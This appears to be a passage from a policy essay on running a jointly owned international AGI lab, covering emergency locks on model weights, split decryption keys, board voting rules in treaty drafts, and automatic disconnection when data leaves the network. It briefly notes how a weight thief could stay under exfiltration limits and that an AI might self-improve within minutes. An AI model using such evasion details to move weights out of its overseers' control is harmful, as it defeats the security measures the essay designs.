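At 09:00 on a Monday, the host country's government orders the lab to reserve the model for the country's armed forces within 24 hours. The government says an attack on the country is imminent.

Something similar happened to a private company on 12 June 2026, when the US government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public, as Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock does not judge whether the decision was wise, but criticizes the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. In a joint lab, an order like this would shut out six of the seven owners.

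The director cannot obey the host, because exclusive use favours one member. At 10:00 she isolates the weights. The lab has already split the key among the seven states, and her staff now wipe every readable copy. The lab tells all seven members, including the host, by noon. She calls a board meeting for 20:00 rather than the latest permitted time, which is an hour after the host's deadline. Five members approve the lock, while the host and an ally vote against it. If soldiers arrive on Tuesday morning, they will not be able to read the disks.

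The host country can still cut off the electricity, arrest the director or order its own citizens on the staff to rebuild what they can from memory. The treaty can grant the lab and its staff immunity, but that helps only if the host respects it. The other members need a second site abroad that holds an encrypted copy of the weights.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) plans for this danger in a joint project led by the United States. It would put half of the computers outside the United States, give the leaders of all nine founding states access to kill switches, and require six of the nine founders to agree before the weights are decrypted. But the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Releasing a model would count as a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds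 of the founders. The list of major decisions does not mention emergency acts. If renewing one counted as an ordinary question, the United States could legally end the lock by voting against renewal, though it would still need five other founders to decrypt the weights.

The split key also undermines the lapse date. If the board had not approved the lock, it would have lapsed on Thursday at 10:00, but the model would have stayed unusable until four states sent in their parts of the key. The treaty can require states to send their parts within a day, but nobody can force a state that refuses. Founders who want a split key should accept that the lock is, in effect, an act that continues by default.

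### Deadlock, and dangers faster than a meeting

All three incidents assume seven members. If the lab had only two, as on the MIRI draft's council, the clause would need both votes. A state that had stolen the weights could then reconnect the lab by not approving the cut. If each state independently backs an order with probability 0.7, the order survives 49% of the time with two members, compared with 87% when four of seven must approve. The MIRI draft also requires both members to agree to recall the Director-General, so one who favours either member is unlikely to be recalled.

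*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a preliminary version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It also includes the thirty-day power, but if the members cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. If each of the fifteen states independently supports a change with the same probability of 0.7, the change survives 95% of the time. Two-thirds of the council can recall the Director-General. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because no agreement would work without the United States and China, and because fewer members can change the rules faster. The smaller council loses that speed when the two countries disagree.

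A two-state lab could add a tie-breaker, such as an expert both states chose before any dispute. If the expert is as likely as each state to back an order, the order's chance of survival rises from 49% to 78%. Neither state would accept being outvoted on releasing a model, but they might accept it for a 14-day disconnection.

Changing the lapse date would not solve the problem. With a limit of 24 hours, the cut on Friday night would end on Saturday night, before most officials were back at work. Under the MIRI draft's thirty-day limit, the director could stop the training run for a month and cost the members $144 million before she needed any votes.

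A deadline for meetings doesn't help, however short, if the damage takes minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it speculative, but not ruled out, that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. An ordinary theft could also be too fast if the thief had a faster connection. At 10 gigabytes a second, the thief would have the whole model in 200 seconds, long before the deputy's fifteen minutes were up.

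For such cases the members have to approve an automatic response in advance. For example, the lab's network could disconnect itself whenever more than 20 gigabytes leave within an hour. At the speed of the Friday theft, that would stop the copying after 200 seconds, with 1% of the weights copied. The rule would also disconnect the lab during any large backup that staff had forgotten to register. A thief who stayed just below the limit could still copy everything in a little over four days. A second limit of 50 gigabytes a day would lengthen that to forty days, which gives the people who read the logs a reasonable chance of noticing.
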